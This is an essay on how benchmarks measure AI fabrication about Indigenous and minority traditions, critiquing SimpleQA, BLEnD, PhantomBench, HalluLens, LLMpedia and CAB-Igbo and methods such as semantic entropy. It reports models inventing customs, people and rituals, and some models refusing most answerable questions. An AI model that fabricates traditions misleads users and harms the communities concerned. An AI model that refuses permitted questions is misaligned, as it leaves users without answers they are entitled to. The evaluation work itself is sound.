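One of the Colombian questions is "In which year was the municipality of Sonsón, Antioquia, Colombia, founded?" It fits SimpleQA's rules because there is an official year that an annotator can find on the web. But a municipality begins with an administrative act, so the word "municipality" limits the answer to the date of that act. If people lived there earlier and have their own account of how they came to be there, a model that gave that account without a year could not be marked correct.

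Zahra and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe the Colombian answers as Spanish colonial records that erase earlier Indigenous histories. Two of the three examples that Haas and colleagues print, Turbo (1840) and Tipacoque (1968), were founded after Spanish rule had ended. The argument about the format doesn't depend on who kept the records, however, because a republic's register of municipalities leaves out earlier settlement just as a colonial one does.

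More questions about Sonsón under the same rules would add more official dates and names. They would make Colombia look better covered without adding any account that its people pass on only by word of mouth.

The marking can also miss invented traditions. Haas and colleagues rewrote the automated judge's instructions for their version so that it marks only the part of a reply that directly answers the question. This is sensible for a test of short facts, because models often add more than the question asked for. But if a model gives the correct year for Sonsón and then describes a harvest ceremony that the first inhabitants never held, the reply earns full marks as long as the ceremony doesn't contradict the year. Models are most likely to invent traditions in this kind of added description.

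A model that gets a fact right in a short answer may still get it wrong in a longer one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked first alone and then as part of a more complex request, using 600 queries in all. The models often answered correctly when a question was asked alone but incorrectly in the longer answer. Errors also tended to come in runs, with one wrong statement making the next more likely. The experiment did not focus on small peoples, but it is relevant to them because someone asking about a ritual will usually want several paragraphs rather than a single fact.

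### A cleaner test is a narrower one

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, keeping the question about Tipacoque and dropping the other two of the three Colombian examples they print. This deals with much of the repetition reported in the audit.

Other steps, however, make the benchmark a poorer test of knowledge about minority and Indigenous traditions. The team deleted questions when sources supported more than one distinct answer. They also deleted 809 questions, almost a third of those left at that stage, because their source websites used the standard settings for disallowing AI companies' crawlers. Respecting those settings is right, and a community that has closed its website to crawlers would presumably approve, but as a result the test is least likely to include the people who guard their knowledge most carefully.

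### How far the audit's score can be trusted

Zahra and colleagues score each question out of 12 by adding up the six parts of the rubric. SimpleQA questions average 1.78. For comparison, they wrote 50 questions on oral traditions, community knowledge, non-Western science and similar subjects, which average 0.64. They call the difference large and conclude that the rubric can separate narrow questions from inclusive ones.

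One part of the rubric, dependence on English-language sources, accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference between SimpleQA and the comparison set. Every SimpleQA question scores 1 on that part, and every comparison question scores 0. On the other five parts together, SimpleQA averages 0.78 and the comparison set 0.64, a gap of 0.14 on a scale that runs to 10. Without the English-language part, the effect size falls from the published 1.01 standard deviations to about 0.12, and with only 50 comparison questions, a gap that small could easily be chance. The share of questions with no fault on the other five parts is also similar, at 54.8 per cent for SimpleQA and 60 per cent for the comparison set.

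The English-language score is doubtful. The paper's abstract says every SimpleQA question requires English-language sources, but the rubric defines a score of 1 as meaning that alternatives exist. The audit also found 72 links to Spanish Wikipedia pages on Colombian municipalities. The two human raters' agreement on this part was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is undefined when every score is identical, so they did not give every question a 1.

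Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was below zero for the focus on individuals and the treatment of the Global South, even after the raters met to settle their disagreements. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that these two parts need more work. Until then, the averages of 0.07 and 0.08 for these parts mean very little.

The automated scores also undercount narrowness. Only 24 per cent of questions were scored as demanding a single truth, although OpenAI imposed that demand on all of them. Only 12.9 per cent were scored as excluding oral knowledge, although every answer needed a supporting web page. SimpleQA's true total could therefore well be higher than 1.78, as acknowledged in the audit's limitations section. The comparison set would need equally careful scoring, preferably by people who did not write it, before anyone could say how far apart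 the two are.

The argument from OpenAI's own rules still holds, and so does the count, which anyone can repeat from the published questions and links. Together they show that SimpleQA has little to do with oral tradition. They don't measure how unfair the test is or show that any model fabricates.

### Translated exams and misplaced holidays

Benchmarks are often translated to make them more international, but the questions still cover the same topics. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from anatomy to law, exists in dozens of languages, and its Igbo and Nepali versions still include questions on US history. Annotators for *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) read 2,850 of the English questions and judged that 28 per cent needed cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe.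 Of the cultural labels that annotators applied, 86.5 per cent were Western and 0.7 per cent were Indigenous, which amounts to a handful of questions at most.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on different parts of the exam. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the culturally neutral ones. This suggests that one overall score can hide differences in cultural knowledge. But some of the contrast would arise anyway, because the neutral questions make up 72 per cent of the whole sample, so those two rankings should be close. The sensitive set is smaller and leans heavily towards the humanities. Since it also mostly concerns the West, a model that ranks higher on it may simply know more about the United States.

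*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions. It took the better approach of having local people write and answer the questions, and nearly all of its annotators had spent more than half their lives in the place they answered for. To make the places comparable, however, the team turned the questions into 500 templates and used all of them for every place, replacing "your country" with the place's name.

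Some question templates didn't suit the regions they were applied to. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the resulting questions, which ask what the main Thanksgiving dish is in Northern Nigeria and how people there celebrate Halloween. Neither holiday exists in those communities. Northern Nigerian annotators answered "I don't know" more often than those from any other region, an average of 1.9 times per question compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Across all regions, these responses were most common for sport and holidays, which fits the idea that many questions came from elsewhere.

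A question about a holiday that a culture doesn't celebrate could be a good test for fabrication. People in Northern Nigeria don't celebrate Thanksgiving, for example, so a model that names a dish they eat for it has invented a custom. BLEnD doesn't use such questions this way. If annotators from even one region marked a question "not applicable to our culture", the team dropped it from the multiple-choice version for every region. This keeps the comparison fair, but it removes the questions most likely to expose an invented tradition.

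BLEnD's short-answer scoring has a related weakness, because it counts refusals, stereotypes and inventions alike as incorrect. In 2024, 16 models averaged 79 per cent on questions about the United States in English and 21 per cent on questions about Northern Nigeria in Hausa, but the 79 per cent of Hausa answers that failed is not a fabrication rate. Myung and colleagues had to read a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers to tell the types of error apart. They found that 48 per cent of those about Ethiopia were stereotypical. They also found a fabrication about Azerbaijan, where GPT-4 had named "Ruslan Cfrov" as the country's most famous basketball player, although no famous player of that name exists. These regions also have millions of inhabitants, so the results provide little direct evidence about a people of a few thousand.

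### What high scores leave unknown

Models have improved a great deal on tests of this kind. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition that reused BLEnD's first version, the two best systems averaged more than 98 per cent on what appear to be the multiple-choice questions. They scored 98 and 96 per cent on Northern Nigeria, but the third-placed system scored only 77. The answers have been public since 2024, so some of this success may come from having seen them. Choosing a local dish from four options is also easier than describing a custom unaided, and it gives a model no opportunity to invent an answer.

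Models scored much lower on general fact tests when the tests came out. In September 2025 the best model on SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly and abstained on about 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4 abstained on 64.5 per cent and answered 54 per cent of the rest correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that November with 6,000 questions and a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, which is the penalty rule described earlier with its threshold at 0.5. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining every time.

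Those scores are more than a year old, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. But even a perfect score from the newest model would leave the same gap, because of where the questions come from. Jackson and colleagues chose 42 topics for their economic importance, in fields that account for 44 per cent of US wages. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative English-language publications, many from American and British sources. Jackson and colleagues warn against extending the results to other cultural contexts.

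Haas and colleagues report that models do almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools such as web search, which is why the researchers test without tools. If two annotators could find an answer online, a model with a search engine can find it too. A fact test made from web pages doesn't measure what the model does when the search finds nothing, or finds somebody else's mistake.

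A model that admits ignorance about an obscure footballer will not necessarily do so about a Hopi ceremony. The habit of abstaining may carry over to some extent, but the results on AA-Omniscience are not encouraging. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. If reliability varies this much between well-documented subjects in a single language, it would be risky to assume that it extends to oral tradition. In BLEnD, which offers a closer comparison, GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, though the questions were in Korean both times.

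### The case for single answers

Single-answer tests are still useful. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so a developer can check every new version of a model on the same questions. The marking is also reliable. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the automated judge's decisions and disagreed with two, so a developer whose model scores badly has little room to argue that the marker misunderstood the answer. The format also makes a benchmark's own faults easier to find, since nobody could have counted the Colombian questions in a test made of private conversations.

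Wei and colleagues at OpenAI say that SimpleQA measures only short answers to questions with one verifiable answer, and that they don't know whether success on it carries over to longer writing. Much of the problem comes from other people treating a SimpleQA score as a measure of general truthfulness.

Some facts about small peoples fit the format well. A test could ask whether a named iwi is a hapū of Te Rarawa, which would have caught the error in Maxwell's conversation with ChatGPT. It could ask for the meaning of the Cree word *amisk*, or the year of the Battle of the Little Bighorn. Members of the community agree on such facts and have no reason to hide them, and a few dozen questions would show whether a model gets the basics wrong. These questions would take more work to write than those in AA-Omniscience. A program can write thousands of those because the facts are already in print,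 but somebody who knows the answers would have to write each question about a small people.

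## Can invention be detected without an answer key?

Researchers can catch some inventions without an answer key by asking a model about things that do not exist, asking it the same question many times, or checking its claims against the web. None of the studies below measured how often a model invents an Indigenous people's traditions. They mostly used trivia, science, medicine, finance and encyclopedia topics, so applying their results to rituals and descent lines is partly inference.

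### Asking about things that do not exist

If a ceremony doesn't exist, any description of it is wrong, so a grader can spot the error without knowing the tradition. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses this principle in a benchmark of more than 62,000 invented names.

The researchers began with lists of real names, including medical and legal terms and the festivals, holidays and historical events recorded in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. A program split the names and recombined the pieces. For events, it joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase from the same list, so "Battle for" and "Wagner" became "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, it could also splice two words. It combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry".

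The program then searched for each name in Dolma, a mostly English collection of web pages, books, academic papers and encyclopedias containing 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It discarded any name that appeared there. The remaining names went into open-ended questions. Some ask whether the thing exists ("Is 'X' a real event?"), while others assume that it does and ask what it is, when it happened or where. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether each reply abstained, and Jung and Gonen counted every other reply as a hallucination. The fabrication rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the total number of replies, including abstentions.

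Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 2.8 per cent of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but 35.0 per cent when asked what they meant. For invented events, places and creative works, the two rates were almost the same, at 29.3 and 28.6 per cent respectively. A ceremony is more like an event than a medical term, so asking first whether it exists may protect users less than the figures for terms suggest.

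The full benchmark tested six small open models. The table gives fabrication rates for four of them on the categories closest to cultural traditions. In each cell, the first figure is for questions about whether the thing exists, and the second is for questions about what it is.

| Model | Festivals (%) | Holidays (%) | Historical events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 / 4.6 | 5.6 / 5.0 | 12.1 / 10.0 |
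| Qwen 3 8B | 2.1 / 32.6 | 2.7 / 10.6 | 4.9 / 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.5 / 78.6 | 12.4 / 52.9 | 17.6 / 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.6 / 95.4 | 45.9 / 93.5 | 50.7 / 90.2 |

When asked about the same invented festivals, one model described fewer than 5 per cent of them and another described 95 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

Larger or more specialised models were not reliably better at abstaining. Llama 3 70B explained 51 per cent of the invented terms, against 26 per cent for the 8B version. A model specialised in law answered 90 per cent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for the general model it came from, although one of the two medical models improved on its general counterpart. Further training on a community's own texts therefore may not make a model abstain more often when asked about that community.

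### From invented names to obscure real ones

People rarely ask about names made up for a test, so the results matter mainly if models treat those names much as they treat real but obscure ones. Jung and Gonen collected rare real names, with at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, with at least 500. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names. The correlation was 0.755 between the rates for invented and rare names and 0.322 between those for invented and common names, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

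The correlation suggests that a model that readily describes invented festivals will probably also answer questions about a ceremony that appears on only a few web pages. It doesn't show how often those answers would be false, because an answer about a rare real thing may be right. Even a name with only a few matches in Dolma belongs to something people have written about, and the experiment included no unwritten rituals. Models may well respond to those as they do to invented ones, since neither kind of name appears in the training text.

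An abstention can also contain a fabrication, which a marker will miss by reading only as far as "I don't know." Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about something related. Eleven of those replies contained false information or referred to things that don't exist. For example, a model asked about an invented ceremony might say that it doesn't know the ceremony, then describe a "similar" one that doesn't exist either.

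Web search may help models abstain when asked about invented names. Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search before answering, often abstained on such names, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure the effect. They expect search to help less when a search for a rare term returns a few matches, and warn that in languages other than English, search may make models abstain on things that do exist.

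### Adapting the test to a tradition

A ritual's absence from the web is poor evidence that it was invented, though for a medical term the same absence is reasonable evidence. PhantomBench's list contains a doubtful case, a supposedly non-existent holiday called the "Octave of Florian", which a program created by joining two real parts of a tradition. In the Catholic calendar, an octave is a feast and the seven days after it. Churches used to keep octaves for their patron saints, and Florian is a patron saint in Austria and Poland, so some parish has probably celebrated this one.

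A text search would miss real ceremonies more often for a people whose ceremonies are largely unwritten. Dolma's search also requires an exact match except for capitalization, so it would miss a real ceremony that writers usually spell another way. Community members therefore have to check each invented name, and one checker may not be enough where clans own separate ceremonies, as among the Hopi. The safest rule is to drop any name that a checker is unsure about.

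Mistakes in the list would distort the result. Suppose a test has 50 invented names and 5 of them turn out to be real. A model that describes those 5 correctly and abstains on the rest would get a fabrication rate of 10 per cent, even though it fabricated nothing. Even with a perfect list, 50 names give only a rough estimate. If a model fabricates on 10 of them, its measured rate is 20 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 34 per cent.

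Inventing an ancestor for a test question is harder than inventing a festival, because recombining parts of real Māori names could easily produce the name of somebody's great-grandmother, and a program can't detect when this happens. It may be better to ask a model about a custom that the whole community agrees it doesn't have, such as Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria, because the people who check the question then don't have to disclose anything private.

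Publishing the invented names could also spread false information. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and put it online. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT could then suggest it to people who described sore, itchy eyes, and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots did the same. A made-up ceremony attributed to a real people could spread in the same way, and members of that people would have to correct it. The ceremony would also stop working as a test item once information about it reached the models. PhantomBench's program can produce fresh names when needed, so a tester can publish the method and the scores without leaving false rituals on the web.

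### When refusing is the error

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on a test made only of invented names. The test therefore also has to include real things that the community is happy to see discussed, with their results reported separately.

One task in the HalluLens benchmark by Bang and colleagues resembles PhantomBench. A program mixes the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make new ones, then checks these against databases of real names. The researchers also have language models make up businesses, events and products, which they look up with a search engine. Another task asks questions that Wikipedia can answer and records how often a model wrongly refuses. The models tested date from 2024.

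| Model | Accepted non-existent things (%) | Refused answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 4.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5 | 1.1 |
| A model that always refuses | 0 | 100 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall fabrication rate of the six models that were tested on all of PhantomBench. That score is less impressive because the model also refused 83 per cent of the answerable questions here. Similarly, in Jung and Gonen's comparison with common names, the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

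Which model is better depends on how much each error matters. If accepting something false and refusing something real count equally, GPT-4o has an average error of 23 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B has 32 per cent. If accepting something false counts three times as much, GPT-4o's average rises to 33 per cent and Llama's falls to 19. A community might reasonably choose the second weighting for descent lines, because someone who gets no answer can still ask a relative, but may not realise they need to after getting a false one. Constantly refusing to name a well-known public festival would also be a failure.

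For unwritten traditions, graders should also record flat denials separately from admissions of ignorance, which PhantomBench doesn't do. Its judge counts pointing out a problem with the question as abstention, so a reply like "there is no such ceremony" would normally pass. That reply is fine if the ceremony is invented, but if the ceremony is real and unwritten, the model has made a false claim about the people who hold it. "I have no information about that" would be the right answer in both cases.

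The way a tester makes up names also seems to affect the test's difficulty. GPT-4o accepted 66 per cent of the names that Bang and colleagues made by mixing real ones, but 19 per cent of those that language models had invented. The two sets of names also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a tester who asks a chatbot to invent ceremonies may end up with an unusually easy test.

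### Asking the same question ten times

Models often guess because their training rewards it, and a guess tends to change when somebody asks again. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to detect errors without an answer key. Their program puts the same question to a model ten times, with settings that let the replies vary. It then groups replies that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the replies are spread across the groups. Two replies belong together if each implies the other. The formula is

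SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of replies in group k. Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten replies agree, and 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) if they all differ. The unit is the nat.

Suppose somebody asks for the father of a particular ancestor, and the ten replies contain four different names.

| Name given | Replies | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
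| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

If nine replies had given one name and the tenth another, the total would be only 0.33. The first set is clearly more suspicious. If the ancestor had only one father and the names belong to different people, at least six of its ten replies must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right name. In the second set, only one reply has to be wrong. The other nine might be right, or they might all repeat the same mistake.

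Grouping the replies requires some knowledge of the tradition. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, their program put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain about when a television service began. There are many more chances for this kind of error in whakapapa, because a recitation that skips generations may have a grandfather where a fuller one has a father. A community evaluator would have to say which differences count as disagreements, but this discloses much less than supplying the genealogy.

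The original results were good for their time, with semantic entropy scoring 0.79 on AUROC across 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. An older entropy measure that ignored meaning scored 0.69. For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions, collected new answers, and compared them. The same method could be used on a description of a ritual, which might contain a dozen claims about who takes part, when and why.

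### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues warned that their method isn't suited to mistakes a model has learned from its training data. A stereotype is one example. Suppose a model is asked ten times who leads a people's harvest ceremony, and answers "a shaman" every time. If the people have no shamans, all ten answers are wrong, but the semantic entropy is still zero. Low entropy shows only that a model's answers are consistent, so the method could also miss Smith's date of 1350 for the "Great Fleet".

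Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took trivia and science questions that four models had answered wrongly, drew 15 more answers to each, and separated the mistakes that stayed the same throughout from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying mistakes well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but its AUROC for the repeated mistakes was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is near or below chance. In a wider comparison of Qwen and Llama models, varying mistakes became much rarer as model size increased, while repeated mistakes stayed about as common or increased slightly. If the same pattern holds for questions about traditions, asking again will catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

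Tests on newer models give some support to this concern. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per question from models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, all ten answers fell into one group for 39 per cent of those in a set of ambiguous trivia questions, and for 99 per cent of those that involved summarising financial texts. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets.

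Part of this failure may come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues compared the answers' overall similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other, and two long summaries can be very similar overall but give different figures. A measure that used degrees of similarity instead of a fixed cut-off raised GPT-5.4's score on the financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75, so the answers probably did differ in some way. Two recitations of twelve generations that disagree about one ancestor could likewise fall into the same group. Asking about one link in the genealogy at a time would be safer.

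Rephrasing the question is a tougher check than repeating it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put trivia and SimpleQA questions to two small models in up to 30 wordings. Of the questions first answered wrongly, some 62 per cent got a right answer under at least one wording or setting, 36 per cent got confident wrong answers every time, and the remaining 2 per cent never got a right answer but drew at least one admission of uncertainty. About ten wordings were enough to sort most mistakes reliably into these groups. The sorting needs an answer key, so a tester without one can't copy the whole procedure.

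Two of their findings are still useful. When a model could produce the right answer, it typically did so under fewer than one in five of the wordings. The most common answer can therefore be false even when the model has learned the right one, so a tester shouldn't treat a majority vote as an answer key. A plain invitation to admit ignorance also works surprisingly well. When the researchers added a version of the instructions with the line "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the share of persistent confident mistakes fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and the share with an admission of uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent.

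The mistakes that models still made after this invitation were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of them on average, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors also gave their highest warning scores to replies that openly expressed uncertainty, so counting every flagged reply as a fabrication would penalise models for honest abstentions. A tester should set abstentions aside first, then measure how well a detector performs on the remaining confident answers.

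Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can reveal some errors that repeating the question misses. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake on every attempt, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake on only 9.6 per cent. If two models each give a stable but different name for an ancestor's father, at least one of them is wrong. This may work less well for traditions than for trivia, because two models trained on the same few ethnographies or tourist websites are likely to agree on the same errors.

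### Checking claims against the web

A program can also split a long answer into separate claims and look for evidence on each. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links the model put in each article. An automated judge then extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia page on the same subject. Where there was no such page, the judge could use material from 133 selected websites, such as encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.

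In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 had a matching Wikipedia page. On average, 68.4 per cent of the claims in those articles were supported, 1.2 per cent were refuted and 30.5 per cent were unverifiable. The unverifiable share grew as the subjects became more obscure, from 4 per cent one link away from the starting article to 43 per cent six links away, though only ten articles were one link away. The refuted share never rose above 2 per cent.

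Saeed and Razniewski's figures don't establish their conclusion that the model isn't making more false claims about obscure subjects and that the shortfall is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". The judge can refute a claim only if its evidence contradicts the claim, and an invention about an obscure subject usually contradicts nothing in print. The refuted share could be very low even if GPT-5-mini had made up every unverifiable claim. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper about the project's public website, more carefully describes these claims as either little-known facts or plausible hallucinations, and says the evidence is not enough to determine which.

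If the judge's decisions are correct, between 1.2 and 31.7 per cent of the claims in articles on subjects with a Wikipedia page could be false. For subjects that Wikipedia lacks, the range is 0.6 to 42.4 per cent, which excludes 122 of the 433 such subjects because the search found no usable evidence for them. Saeed and Razniewski also report precision, the share of supported and refuted claims that were supported. Precision is 97.1 per cent for the random sample because it excludes every claim the judge couldn't check. An article on a small people's traditions could therefore be mostly invented and still have a precision close to 100 per cent.

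The judge makes mistakes. A human marker reviewed 99 of its decisions on Wikipedia evidence, 33 from each category, and labelled 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. The refuted category is therefore the least reliable, although correcting it would change its already small share very little.

### What "unverifiable" can mean

GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia article on the Māori language, *Te Reo Māori*, says that Māori oral tradition ties the language to ancestral figures "such as Kupe, Toi, and Hotu Matuʻa". Kupe and Toi belong to Māori tradition, but Hotu Matuʻa is the founding ancestor of Rapa Nui (Easter Island), thousands of kilometres away. A checker that looks only at Wikipedia's page on the Māori language would probably find nothing about him and mark the claim unverifiable. Printed sources could correct the error, but only if the checker also searched for pages about a different people.

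The same article names Dorothy Wills among linguists who worked on the sounds of Polynesian languages. If a search found nothing about her, a checker still couldn't tell whether GPT-5-mini had invented her or named a real but obscure author.

A claim about a living tradition may be true even if a search finds no support for it. It may come from a book that nobody has digitised, from something elders say but have never written down, or from restricted knowledge that a community has deliberately kept off the web. A language model is unlikely to know such things unless somebody has leaked or published them, so invention is often the more likely explanation for a very specific claim. But an automated judge can't establish that from an empty search, and if the claim is restricted knowledge, trying to verify it in public would expose it further.

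"Supported" also needs some caution, because the source itself can be wrong. The 1350 date for the Great Fleet would pass a check against older reference works, and a machine translation in the Greenlandic Wikipedia could pass a check against that edition. LLMpedia's selected websites reduce this risk by excluding low-quality pages, but the types of site Saeed and Razniewski list don't include communities' own websites, where the best evidence may be.

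Web-checking is more useful for deciding which claims people should read. At the rates for articles with a Wikipedia page, a community evaluator would read about 305 of every 1,000 claims, plus a sample of the supported ones. For subjects that Wikipedia lacks but the selected websites cover, the number rises to about 418, plus the sample. For a people with hardly any reliable pages about them, the evaluator would have to read nearly all the claims.

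## What happens when native speakers write the questions and mark the answers?

When a tradition has few reliable written sources, someone who knows it has to check what models write about it. The most thorough published test built this way is CAB-Igbo, a benchmark about the Igbo of southern Nigeria. Uzor and colleagues, who also criticized BLEnD's Thanksgiving question, released it in October 2026. Native speakers helped write and check the questions and mark the answers.

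Norman and colleagues concluded "the hard way" that hallucination scores lack validity if experts are absent when the questions are written. For their case study with 64 questions, they wrote the voting questions with a political practitioner, but wrote the medical questions themselves and asked a physician only for the answers. Outsiders often don't know what is worth asking, which can lead to questions such as one about Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria.

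### How the questions were made

CAB-Igbo has 296 questions in six domains: 73 on food, 67 on religion and festivals, 58 on kinship and family life, 38 on proverbs and other oral tradition, 35 on etiquette and social customs, and 25 on funerals. A native speaker and an Igbo linguist designed them from community sources, without taking text from the web. Other native speakers then checked each one for accuracy, language and cultural fit, and the team changed or dropped any question they disagreed about. One question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Another is about why a child may be buried without mourning rites, and answering it requires an understanding of the *ogbanje* belief system.

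Each question has a multiple-choice form and an open-ended form. The multiple-choice form has four options, and each wrong option represents a particular kind of misunderstanding. The open-ended form asks the model to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

| Kind of wrong option | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Applies Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
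| Shallow description | Recognises the surface but misses the meaning | 256 |
| Neighbouring people | Substitutes a Yoruba or Hausa custom | 174 |
| Pan-African generalisation | Substitutes a stereotype about Africa as a whole | 166 |

One question concerns the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which means that sharing starts with the extended family and only then moves to the nuclear family. The only wrong option Uzor and colleagues print for it is the Western one, that everyone must get an equal individual portion regardless of family hierarchy, "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Under their definitions, a neighbouring-people option would give a Yoruba or Hausa rule for sharing, and a pan-African option would be a vague statement about African communities.

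Questions written by native speakers still had to have a single answer. The instructions tell question writers to avoid regional variation that makes more than one answer valid, so a question about a custom that differs between two Igbo towns would have to be reworded or left out. SimpleQA's rules had much the same effect. Uzor and colleagues tried to measure regional knowledge by telling models to answer as somebody from Imo or from Ebonyi, two Igbo states. Scores for the two differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, which they read as a sign that the state names carry no meaning for the models. But as they also note, the correct option was the same for both states, so a model with excellent regional knowledge would have produced the same result.

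### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues tested eight models. For the open-ended form, a native-speaking linguist marked the answers to a sample of 59 questions. Each model gave 177 answers, one to each question under each of three conditions: entirely in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo. The counts below follow from the published percentages and average scores.

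| Result on the same 59 questions | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right option | 154 (87.0%) | 172 (97.2%) |
| Explained it fully correctly | 4 (2.3%) | 46 (26.0%) |
| Explained it partly correctly | 3 (1.7%) | 2 (1.1%) |
| Scored zero for cultural accuracy | 170 (96.0%) | 129 (72.9%) |

None of the other six models explained more than 4.5 per cent of the answers fully correctly. The gap would remain even with credit for partly correct answers, which would raise GPT-4o mini only to 4.0 per cent and Gemini to 27.1.

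Other studies have found similar gaps. CAB-Igbo borrows its paired format from *MyCulture* (2025), a benchmark of more than 2,600 questions in Malay about Malaysia's peoples. Uzor and colleagues say that *MyCulture* also found models much better at choosing than at explaining. In *TALES* (2025), a study of stories about Indian communities, models misrepresented cultures in the stories but answered separate questions about those cultures with surprisingly high accuracy.

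The multiple-choice scores may overstate what the models know. In English, even the two smallest, both Llama models with 8 billion parameters, picked the right option more than 96 per cent of the time. They may recognise far more than they can explain, but it is also possible that the options make the answer easy to guess. "Absolute egalitarianism" sounds like modern political writing, and someone who had never heard the proverb could guess that it wasn't traditional Igbo wisdom. With 292 Western options among 296 questions, nearly every question could have one like it. Still, ruling out one option in four only raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25 to 33 per cent, so several of the wrong options would have to be easy to rule out to explain a score of 96 per cent.

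Uzor and colleagues did not run the simple check of showing the models the four options without the question. If the models still picked the right option most of the time, their multiple-choice scores would be a poor measure of what they know about Igbo culture. The study did find that these scores changed for reasons unrelated to cultural knowledge. Four models did significantly worse when the options were in a different order. Telling a model to answer as a particular Igbo person raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 10.4 points and lowered the score of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages, by 5.5.

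Weak answer options would make the gap look bigger. They can't explain the low scores on open-ended questions, which had no options, but those scores depend on how the answers were marked.

### What the 93 per cent counts

The marker also labelled what was wrong with each answer. Of the 472 English answers, 93 per cent had "hallucination" as their first label and 4 per cent were correct. The 93 per cent figure is the closest thing to a published fabrication rate for one people's traditions, though its denominator includes any abstentions and blank replies. Some of the errors were clearly fabrications, such as the social labels AfriqueQwen invented and the wrong meanings it gave to rituals.

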